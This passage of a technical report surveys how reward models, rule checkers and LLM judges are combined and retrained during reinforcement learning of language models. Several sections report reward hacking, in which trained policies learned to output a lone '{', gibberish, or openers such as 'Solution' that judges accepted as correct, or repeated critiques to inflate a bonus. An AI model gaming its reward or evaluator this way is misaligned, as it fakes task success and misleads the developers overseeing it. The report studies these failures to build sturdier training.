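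Gupta and Joshi describe a less encouraging result from the study with the "python" trigger, in which the researchers switched to a trusted checker at intervals. They had to use the trusted checker on every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. The results may differ because switching leaves the trigger's reward intact on the other steps, while the audit correction can push against accepted errors in every update.

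### Rescuing rejected answers

Rule checkers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting right answers. A checker may reject "180 minutes", for instance, when the reference answer is "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. Over 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% of the right answers. On a harder set of problems, that share fell to 78%.

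*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule checker had rejected. Two language models both judged 38.5% of them correct, and the team found only one mistake when they checked 200 of these by hand. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference.

False rejections are especially harmful on hard prompts. Early in one of *TinyV*'s training runs, the checker rejected all eight answers to about half the prompts, but according to a language model's labels, only 35% of the prompts had no right answer. The policy learns nothing when all eight answers are rejected. If a second check accepts one right answer, that answer gets an advantage of 1 and the other seven get −1/7 each. A false rejection does more damage if the checker accepts another answer in the group, because the rejected answer then gets a negative advantage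 and the policy learns to avoid it.

*TinyV* adds a model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks only rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi put the gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each training step taking 6% longer, but they note that the model's rate of false acceptances is unreported.

Huang and colleagues tested the same arrangement with a general reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters as the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, and it averaged 57.3% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rule checker alone. Adding the judge made training take 25.7% longer, but training for longer with the rule checker alone did not close the gap. On general science questions, where the rule checker recognized only 47% of right answers, the judge added 3.6 points. The mathematics figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which inflates the scores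 of both methods.

### How policies exploit a second chance

The team then fine-tuned the small judge to verify answers, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of rejected answers. It accepted 62% of the correct answers in the set, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

The more accurate judge produced a worse policy when used in reinforcement learning. After about 450 iterations, the rewards rose sharply, and GPT-4o's scores for the same policy later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or long gibberish, which the judge accepted. The best checkpoint reached 55.6%, barely above the rule checker alone.

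A second stage that can only turn rejections into acceptances can add false acceptances but can't remove them, so the policy has to fool only the weaker of the two scorers. The rule checker's high precision doesn't prevent this, because nonsense fails the rules and therefore always reaches the judge.

A policy can gain from tricking the judge even if the trick usually fails. When Huang and colleagues gave the fine-tuned judge empty symbols in place of answers, it accepted 29.5% of them. On a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, an empty symbol would earn about three times as much reward on average as a real attempt. If the judge rechecked accepted answers instead of rejected ones, an empty symbol would also have to pass the rule checker.

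Before fine-tuning, the judge accepted 23.6% of the empty symbols, yet the policy did not exploit this during training. The team suspects the policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. They also tested xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without reasoning first. It accepted only 0.2% of the empty symbols, and during training its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. One explanation is that a misleading answer can steer a judge's written reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues instead found that policies trained with reasoning judges were graded higher than those trained with direct judges, but their judges graded open-ended answers.

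### Strong judges and trivial answers

Larger judges can make the same mistake. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted as correct. The team then tested ten such non-answers, including a colon and a blank space, on five sets of questions, giving the judges the reference answer each time.

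| Judge | Non-answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one non-answer on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool with these openers. But larger judges were not always harder to fool, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did much worse than the 7-billion one.

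Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable. It lowered the larger Qwen model's average to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt worked much better on mathematics, where the judge can often compare the answer directly with the reference. This cut the larger model's rate from 78.7% to 2.8% on one set of competition problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions.

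Retraining the judge was the most effective fix. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these openings as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model on the result. The retrained judge rejected almost all the non-answers and agreed with human verdicts as closely as GPT-4o did.

They did not test the retrained judge in reinforcement learning, where the policy can search for new weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe another study that tested a retrained judge during training. Fine-tuning the judge on known tricks prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred without it, but a new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 9–31% of the time. A developer who rescues rejected answers should therefore also audit a sample of the rescues. This takes little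 work if there are few rescues, and a sudden rise in their number would be a warning.

### Ranking answers within each verdict

A second scorer can also add information without overturning any verdicts. In HERO, the method that Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, propose, a rule checker accepts or rejects each answer, and a reward model ranks the answers within each of the two sets. If *s* is an answer's reward-model score, its reward is

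$$\hat r = c + \alpha\left(2\,\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} - 1\right)$$

where *c* is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, and *s*_min and *s*_max are the lowest and highest scores in the same set. The constant α can differ between the two sets. Suppose it is 0.05 for both, two accepted answers score 3 and 1, and two rejected ones score 2 and −2. Their rewards are 1.05, 0.95, 0.05 and −0.05. The reward model alone would have placed one of the rejected answers above an accepted one.

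Rule checkers and reward models complement each other because they tend to make opposite mistakes. On 750 answers to problems that are hard to check, one rule checker accepted no wrong answers but only 68% of the right ones. A reward model with a low threshold accepted 92% of the right ones, but about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. On two tests with hard-to-check answers, the model trained with HERO averaged 66.3%, compared with 57.1% when trained with the rule checker alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone. On tests with easily checked answers, the scores were 62.0%, 58.3% and 56.4%, respectively. HERO's advantage on the hard-to-check tests was smaller when the training problems were also hard to check (56.5%, against 54.2% and 53.7%). Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model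 with a 72-billion-parameter one made little difference, so a larger one may not be worth the money in this design.

Ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones. It gives the policy something to learn from when the checker rejects a whole group, but it also lets the policy gain reward by fooling the reward model. With α = 0.05, fooling the reward model adds at most 0.1 to an answer's reward, while passing the checker adds about 1, so the effect is small in a group with both accepted and rejected answers. If the checker rejects every answer, the reward model's small differences are the only signal, and GRPO usually scales them up to the size that differences have in a mixed group. The policy would then learn from the reward model alone on the problems it can't yet solve.

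## How does relabelling with the judge keep the cheap model accurate?

When a judge rechecks an answer, it corrects only that answer's score. The reward model is unchanged and will make the same mistake on the next similar answer, so the judge will have to correct it again. In *relabelling*, developers retrain the reward model on the judge's labels, so each label also helps the model score similar answers correctly.

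### Why a reward model goes out of date

Suppose the quality of a summary rises with its length up to 200 words and then falls. The first policy writes summaries of 50 to 150 words, and a very simple reward model learns from labelled pairs of them that longer is better, which ranks all these pairs correctly. Training the policy against this reward model makes the summaries longer. Once they are 250 to 400 words long, the reward model ranks every pair wrongly, although its weights haven't changed. This growing mismatch between the answers a reward model learned from and the answers it scores is called *drift*.

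More labels on the first policy's answers would not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that if a reward model is too simple to match the true preferences everywhere, the version that best fits the first policy's answers generally differs from the one that best fits the current policy's, even with unlimited data. In the example, the best rule is "longer is better" for short summaries and "shorter is better" for long ones. A larger reward model could learn both rules, but only if its training data included some long summaries.

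### The relabelling loop

1. Sample pairs of answers from the current policy.
2. Have the judge label the better answer in each pair.
3. Combine the new labels with those from earlier rounds.
4. Retrain the reward model on the combined data.
5. Train the policy against the new reward model for a set number of updates, then return to step 1.

Relabelling takes far fewer judge calls than judging every answer. The 200-update run described at the start of this report needed 51,200 verdicts. If the judge labelled 1,000 pairs before the first update and again after every 50, the run would need only 4,000, under 8% as many. Training would also pause for the judge only four times, whereas in a cascade it pauses at nearly every update.

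The loop first used human labels. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used people's comparisons of short clips to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Asking for comparisons throughout training worked better than gathering them all at the start. With labels gathered beforehand, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. In 2022, Anthropic applied repeated reward model updates to language models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi write in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) that the aim was to fix a reward model that was unreliable on high-scoring answers because it had seen few of them. Meta also collected fresh human labels to update its reward models for Llama 2 in 2023.

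Many recent experiments replace the people with a much larger reward model, because it can label any number of answers and measure how good the trained policy is by the same standard. These experiments test the loop, but they give little evidence of how well it works when the judge makes mistakes.

### What to keep from earlier rounds

Wolf and colleagues ran the loop for four rounds with small models: a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 million and a labeller of 7 billion. Each round added labels for 1,000 prompts, and the team trained a new reward model from the same base model. Training on all the labels gathered so far worked better than training on only the newest 1,000 or on a mix of old and new labels of the same total size.

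All three did much better than a single round. The reward model trained on all the labels had four times as much data by the fourth round, which alone could explain its gain. The reward model trained only on the newest labels had no more data than the first one, so its improvement must come from training on more recent answers.

The summary example shows why the old labels are still useful. Without them, the reward model would be retrained only on long summaries and might learn that shorter is always better. The policy would then shorten its summaries past the ideal length, and the next round would have to reverse the rule again.

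Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging either their scores or their weights. With the smallest reward models, neither method clearly beat using the latest model alone. Averaging scores did better with reward models of 160 million parameters, but it requires every reward model to score every answer.

Retraining can also change the size of the scores. A reward model trained on more data may become more confident and give a margin of 2 where the previous one gave 1. The advantages then double while the penalty for moving away from the starting policy stays the same, so the policy moves further. Developers can prevent this by dividing the scores by their standard deviation on a fixed set of answers. GRPO has a similar effect because it divides by the standard deviation within each group. Retraining may also add a constant to every score.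 The constant cancels within a group, but it can make the average reward jump even if the answers haven't improved.

### How often to relabel

Relabelling more often keeps the reward model closer to the policy, but each round adds overhead beyond the labelling. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared several schedules in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. The policy and the reward model each had about 9 billion parameters, and a larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied up to 200,000 labels. In one schedule, the researchers collected all the labels on responses from the starting policy. In another, they collected 25,600 labels at a time, then retrained both models from their starting points on all the labels so far. In a third, they updated both models slightly after every 64 labels.

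Both schedules with fresh answers did much better than gathering the labels beforehand. The most efficient version matched the fixed schedule's 200,000-label result with fewer than 20,000 labels, but it also chose which pairs to label, so fresh answers alone don't explain the tenfold reduction. We also can't tell from this comparison whether a reward model should restart or continue from its latest weights, because the interval changed at the same time.

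Updating after every batch had a problem of its own. With earlier methods of this kind, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues fixed this with a small change to the update. If the reward model gives answer *y* a probability *p* of beating *y′*, the signal for making *y* more likely is

$$p - \tfrac12 + \epsilon$$

where ε is a small positive number that the earlier methods lacked. The system applies the rule to both answers in a pair. With *p* = 0.7, the signals without ε are 0.2 and −0.2. With ε = 0.05, they are 0.25 and −0.15, so the update encourages the better answer more than it discourages the worse one. One plausible reason this helps is that discouraging an answer moves probability to other answers, which may be worse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but gave a weaker final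 policy.

In the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, retraining the reward model after every 100,000 training samples gave a better policy than retraining it after every 50,000 or 25,000. They used PPO, an algorithm that trains a separate model to predict the policy's reward, and they reset that model whenever the reward model changed. Its predictions were poor for a while after each reset, and frequent resets left little time for them to improve. RLOO and GRPO don't use such a model, so shorter intervals should work for them.

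### Fresh judge labels at every update

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test with a language model as labeller. The policy being trained is itself a judge that compares two answers, writes a critique and names the better answer. It earns a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a bonus for a sound critique. GPT-5 mini decides whether the critique is sound by comparing its main points with those of a critique written by a person.

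Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, the team used a reward model called MetaRM to predict the bonus. At each update, GPT-5 mini labelled the policy's new critiques of pairs with a human critique. MetaRM trained on those labels and then scored the policy's critiques of the other pairs. The policy trained on both sets of rewards.

To test the method, the team split a dataset in half and used the human critiques for only one half. Updating MetaRM throughout training gave about the same accuracy as having GPT-5 mini label everything, but used half as many labels. A MetaRM frozen after its initial training did worse. It started out about as accurate as the updated version, but gradually became less accurate as the policy's critiques changed, while the updated version stayed accurate. Giving the bonus on only half of the data was worse than giving no bonus.

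The extra labelling and training made each update take 26% longer for a policy with 7 billion parameters (196 seconds instead of 156) and 17% longer for one with 32 billion. These figures apply when GPT-5 mini labels critiques while the policy is still writing others. Without this overlap, the smaller policy's updates took 289 seconds.

In the full run, the smaller policy averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for one trained without the bonus. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but that doesn't match its seven scores.) This comparison measures the value of rewarding good critiques, not of updating MetaRM.

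The quality of the labels depended heavily on the human critiques. Of 49 critiques the team had checked by hand, GPT-5 mini judged 42 correctly when it could compare them with a person's critique, but only 24 without one. Late in some longer runs, the policy began repeating the same critique many times, and its bonus rose while its verdicts got worse. In response, the team told the labelling model to check for repetition first.

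The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system whose developers used a judge's labels less often. The judge worked through several steps and was too slow to score answers during reinforcement learning. It also sorted answers into only three grades, which gave the policy little to learn from. The developers therefore collected answers from the policy at different stages of training, including reinforcement learning, and trained a reward model to rank them in the order of the judge's grades. The reward model started from the judge's weights, so it could build on what the judge had already learned.

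### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues try to correct for drift without any new labels. Their method retrains the reward model on the original pairs but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to write. For a pair of answers *y*₁ and *y*₂ to prompt *x*, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

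where π is the probability that a policy writes the answer. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the first answer and twice as likely to write the second, the pair counts six times. With enough data, a reward model trained on the weighted pairs fits the current policy's answers as well as one trained on fresh labels.

When data is limited, a few pairs can dominate. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each of 100 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes 131 times as likely. The team therefore raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which makes them nearly equal. For example, a weight of one million becomes 1.014.

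On a summarization task, the method raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy against the reference summaries from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the original labels and judged the final policies, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%, based on a single run.

Reweighting probably explains only a small part of this gain. The method also measures the penalty for moving away from the policy's latest version instead of its first one, which lets it move further. The team tested the changes separately, with one run each:

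| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the model that predicts rewards | 60.0% |
| PPO, measuring the penalty from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Changing the penalty alone accounts for about two thirds of the total gain. Reweighting seems unlikely to explain the rest, because the weights are so close to equal. A difference of a few points may be noise, since runs that differed only in the power applied to the weights varied between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend.

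Reweighting also cannot add information about answers the first policy never wrote. If all the labelled summaries are 150 words or shorter, reweighting them cannot teach the reward model that 400 words is too long.

### Updating without a judge

Two other methods use the policy's new answers but create the labels themselves. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that training has improved the policy. It pairs an answer from the updated policy with one from the previous policy, labels the newer answer as better, and retrains the reward model on these pairs. It drops a pair if the current reward model scores the newer answer much lower.

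A Llama-3-8B policy trained this way reached a length-corrected win rate of 54.1% on AlpacaEval, compared with 47.2% for a policy trained for more rounds with a fixed reward model. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, almost entirely because it improved on reasoning questions. The updated reward model also helped a different policy, Mistral-7B, which reached 46.8% instead of 42.0%. Older data helped, as it did in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, and both the policy and the reward model got worse when Shi and colleagues left out the preference pairs labelled by the original reward model.

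*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, which relies on the reward model's own scores. The reward model learns to predict the average score of the policy's answers to each prompt. Further training then raises the scores of answers above this average and lowers the scores of those below it. Early in training, SAVE leaves out answers that score close to the average, because their labels are the most doubtful.

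SAVE raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter reward model over six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. More training on ordinary preference data would have raised it to 76.4%, and SAVE with a fixed policy raised it to 76.5%. Learning from a changing policy added 0.8 points, but nearly two thirds of that came from JudgeBench, a small benchmark. A new policy trained with the improved reward model scored 54.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 51.7% for one trained with the original.

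Both methods can make a reward model more consistent, but neither can independently detect that a high-scoring answer is bad. If the policy starts writing overlong summaries that the reward model overrates, Mutual-Taught labels them as improvements, and its filter keeps them because the reward model scores them highly. SAVE raises their scores further. The proof by Moya and colleagues about false acceptances applies here too, so even a few labels from a judge add information that these methods lack.

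### How the policy affects its next reward model

In the relabelling loop, the policy writes the answers that the next reward model learns from. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that ignoring this influence can make the loop fail, which they call *alignment collapse*. The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, the next reward model trains mostly on such answers, and the reward model's errors can persist or grow.

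They ask what a policy would do if it took the next retraining into account. Such a policy would maximize

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \bar g^\top I(x,y)$$

Here *I*(*x*, *y*) is how the reward model's weights would change if answer *y* counted slightly more in its training data, and ḡ is the direction in weight space that raises the average score of the policy's answers. Ordinary training uses only the first term, *r*.

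The second term is too expensive to compute exactly for a large model. The team replaces it with an estimate of how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. For numerical labels, this gives

$$\tilde r(x,y) \approx r(x,y) - \gamma\,\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla r(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where *U* is the label the answer would receive, ‖∇*r*‖² measures how strongly its score responds to training, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose γ‖∇*r*‖² is 0.5. An answer with a score of 7 and a label of 4 ends up with 7 − 0.5 × 3 = 5.5. An answer with a score of 4 and a label of 7 also gets 5.5. The correction removes the advantage of the overrated answer before the reward model has been retrained.

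Using this formula during training requires a label for every answer, which defeats the purpose of a cheap reward model. The team therefore also tested an estimate based on how each answer's score changed in the reward model's latest retraining. If the score fell, the model had probably overrated the answer and may still do so.

In one experiment, a Llama-3.2-1B policy trained for 500 rounds. In each round, it wrote eight answers and learned from the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. Another Llama-3.2-1B model supplied the labels, and Qwen3.5-9B compared the final policies on 817 questions. Against ordinary relabelling, the policy trained with the label-based correction won 440 comparisons and lost 256. The policy trained with the cheaper estimate won 242, lost 201 and tied 374.

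The label-based correction used the labeller's preferences to choose among all eight answers, so some of its larger gain may come from that extra information rather than from foresight. The cheaper estimate avoids this problem, but its lead is small. These results also compare the policies only with each other, so they don't show that ordinary relabelling made the policy worse than it was at the start.

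If the labeller is a judge with a weakness, the correction could make rewards less accurate. Suppose the judge gives a 7 to an empty answer that the reward model scores at 4. The correction raises that answer's reward, so the policy would learn to exploit the judge before the reward model had copied the mistake.

The collapse seems to depend on conditions that developers can control. It appeared in a small simulation where the reward model trained on only the 50 most recent samples. Gauthier and colleagues found it most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true preferences. A larger reward model made ordinary relabelling much more reliable.

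Wolf and colleagues kept all the old labels and saw the opposite trend, with the scores of the reward model and the labeller moving closer together over four rounds. In the first round, the labeller's scores fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth they stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some reward hacking remained after the fourth.

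That result also depended on restarting the policy from its original weights in every round. When the team continued from the latest policy, with a fixed-size mix of old and new labels, the policy did not recover from the reward hacking it had already learned, and its average score from the labeller stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Starting each round from a point between the previous round's starting and final weights worked better, but not as well as a full restart. Each restart requires another complete training run, which may be more expensive than the judge's labels.

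## Does choosing which samples to label beat labelling at random?

Choosing which samples to label sometimes beats random labelling by a wide margin, but it did not in the most direct test on policies that learn from their own answers. The relabelling loop usually draws its pairs at random. With *active selection*, the system instead uses a fixed labelling budget on the samples predicted to teach the model most.

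Active selection uses the labels as training data and may leave the unselected samples unused, whereas in a cascade the samples that don't go to the judge still have a usable score from the reward model. Random choice is also harder to beat in active selection than in a cascade, because a label that agrees with the reward model can still be a useful training example.

Selection has a cost of its own, since the system usually has to generate and score more answers than it labels. Let *n*_random and *n*_active be the numbers of labels that the two approaches need to reach the same quality, *c*_J the price of a label and *c*_S the extra cost of selecting one sample. Selection saves money if

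$$\frac{c_S}{c_J} < \frac{n_{\text{random}}}{n_{\text{active}}} - 1$$

If selection cuts the number of labels to a sixth, it can cost up to five times as much per remaining label as the labelling itself before it becomes more expensive than labelling at random. A selection rule that doesn't reduce the number of labels loses money even if it is very cheap.

### Pairs with a large quality gap

The most favorable results come from Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Their system builds a preference dataset in batches:

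1. Thirty open models from 12 families answer each prompt.
2. An ensemble of small output networks on a frozen language model predicts a score for each answer, with an uncertainty.
3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 answers.
4. A judge grades both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average becomes the preferred one.
5. The ensemble trains on all the labels so far, and the next batch begins.

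The rules use different criteria to pick a pair of answers to label. Suppose answers A, B, C and D have predicted scores of 3.0, 2.8, 1.0 and −1.0, with uncertainties of 0.2, 0.3, 1.5 and 0.3. InfoMax picks the pair with the least certain outcome, which is B and C. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a plausible score for every answer, takes the best, and repeats this for the second answer, so it most often picks A and B. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, which is the difference in scores plus both uncertainties. That pair is A and D, with a gap of 4.0 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 4.5. DRTS also tends to pick a pair with a large gap, but it takes the best answer from one random draw of scores and the worst from another.

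The team trained a policy and a separate reward model on each dataset. The policy was trained with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the table shows their gains over it in points. The policy column gives the average gain across four benchmarks, and the reward-model column gives the gain on RewardBench 2.

| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
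|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax (least certain outcome) | 2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| DTS (two likely winners) | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| DRTS (large gap) | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB (large gap) | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.8 points for policies or 2 points for reward models. By that standard, the two large-gap rules beat random choice in both columns, while InfoMax and DTS trained worse policies than random choice. DTS is good at finding strong answers, but the policy learns little from comparing two strong answers.

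With either large-gap rule, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better policy than 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the claim that selection needs one sixth of the labels. Selection reduced the number of labels much less for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on a complete dataset built without active selection. Random pairs also worked well for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than a large gap when the labels train a reward model.

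The system needs fewer labels but more answers, 30 per prompt instead of two. If judging a pair costs 5.6 cents, the price estimated earlier for one long judgement, a sixfold cut in labels saves money only if each of the 28 extra answers costs less than a cent. The policy trained with DRTS beat the one trained with random choice by 18 points on AlpacaEval and 9 on a test of truthfulness, but by only 2 to 3 points on mathematics and instruction following.

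In the last row of the table, the best policy came from pairs that no judge had seen. The system assumed that the larger Qwen model's answer was better. The same approach produced a poor reward model and worked much less well with two alternatives to DPO. Still, a developer may not need an expensive judge to pick the better answer when the quality gap is large enough.

### Problems with checkable answers

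In mathematics, the label that is hard to obtain is often the correct answer to a problem. Without it, a system can use a *majority vote*, which treats the policy's most common answer as correct and rewards every response that agrees. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that training on this vote soon collapsed. Rewarding wrong majority answers made them more common in later rounds.

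Their method, CARE, buys correct answers for 20% of the problems. To decide which labels are worth buying, the team compares the advantages *A* that the correct answer would give with the advantages *Ã* that the majority vote gives:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert_2$$

Suppose the answer is 12 in five of eight responses and 15 in the other three. If 12 is correct, *s* is zero and the label changes nothing. If 15 is correct, every advantage has the wrong sign, so the label reverses the update and *s* is 5.7. If the correct answer is 20, which appears in no response, the true advantages are all zero, so the label only cancels the update and *s* is 2.8.

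Computing *s* requires the label, so CARE instead uses two small classifiers whose inputs are the policy's internal states, the response lengths and how the answers split. The first identifies majority votes that are probably right, and CARE trains on those without obtaining labels. The second estimates *s* for the other problems. CARE obtains labels for those with the highest estimates and discards the rest.

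The team trained three Qwen3 models and averaged their accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% correct answers, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, where the responses disagree most | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20%, with the largest true *s* | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
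| CARE, 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All correct answers | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE recovered 55–88% of the gap between majority voting and full labelling. Labelling the problems with the most disagreement did no better overall than labelling problems at random.

Much of CARE's lead over random choice probably comes from the problems it discards. The rule with access to the true *s* made perfect choices by that measure, yet it scored below CARE at every size because it still trained on the majority vote for the other 80% of problems. The other selection methods also improved when their unlabelled problems were dropped. Selection also helped, since CARE got worse when a random choice replaced its second classifier. For a hybrid reward, this suggests discarding doubtful reward-model scores that the judge has no time to check, which requires no judge calls.

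Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn More with Less*, also found that standard selection rules at first showed no clear advantage over random choice. They picked 10% of the problems in a mathematics dataset before training a small Qwen model. Five runs with random choice averaged 31.0%, and rules based on uncertainty, variety or a language model's assessment scored between 30.4% and 31.1%.

Their own rule looks for problems on which the policy's confidence matches its correctness. During training, it ranks each problem by

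$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{A_j}{U_j}$$

where *U*ⱼ is the perplexity of response *j*, which is high when the policy finds its own words unlikely. (The full version can give wrong responses a different weight.) If a right response has an advantage of 1 and a perplexity of 1.25, and a wrong one has −1 and 2, the problem scores (0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 0.15. Swapping the perplexities gives −0.15. Training on the top 30% of each batch gave Qwen2.5-7B 72.9% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 73.2% for training on everything and 68.2% for a random 30%.

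This rule saves computation on the updates but no judge calls, because it needs the advantages and therefore a reward for every response. A simpler rule in the same experiment chooses the 30% of problems in each batch with the highest perplexity. It requires no rewards, so a judge could score the responses to just those problems. It scored 72.1%, and it also beat random choice with two other models and on a second benchmark. Perplexity helped much less when the team used it to pick the problems once, before training (71.0%, against 70.8% for random choice), so the selection seems to need updating as the policy changes.

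### Which rewards to reveal in small games

In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied which states to label in grid worlds and simple video games, where they could search for the best set. The agent learned from recorded play, but saw the reward in only a limited number of states and assumed it was zero everywhere else.

No simple rule was best in every environment. In one with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, revealing half of the rewards at random gave an average return of 0.7 out of 1, while rules that favored frequently visited states gave 0.2. The recorded play rarely passed through the doorway, so those rules left it out. In an environment with a cliff, however, revealing 30% of the rewards at random gave an average return of −1,275, compared with −93 for a rule based on the states the current agent visited.

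The best sets of labels covered states on good paths, states from which an agent could get back to a good path, and penalties. Penalties matter early because an agent that assumes zero reward for an unlabelled trap has no reason to avoid it. Language models have far too many possible answers to search for the best set this way. But the same problem arises if a developer gives unlabelled answers a neutral score, because bad answers that the judge hasn't scored then aren't penalised.

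### Where random selection won

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested active selection in *online DPO*. In this method, the policy writes new answers throughout training, a scorer labels pairs of them, and the policy learns from the labels. Lee and colleagues trained four policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The scorers ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, through the stronger Beaver and Skywork reward models to three GPT-5 judges.

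Their active rule has two steps. It first picks the prompts on which the policy's answers have the highest entropy, estimated from *M* answers as

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log \pi(y_m \mid x)$$

It then picks the pairs with the largest *implicit reward margin*. In DPO, an answer's implicit reward measures how much more likely training has made that answer, so a large margin means the policy has already come to strongly favor one answer over the other.

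The team ran each combination three times. They measured how often the training scorer preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's, and how much the policy's average accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. These are some of the results:

| Task, scorer and policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
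|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

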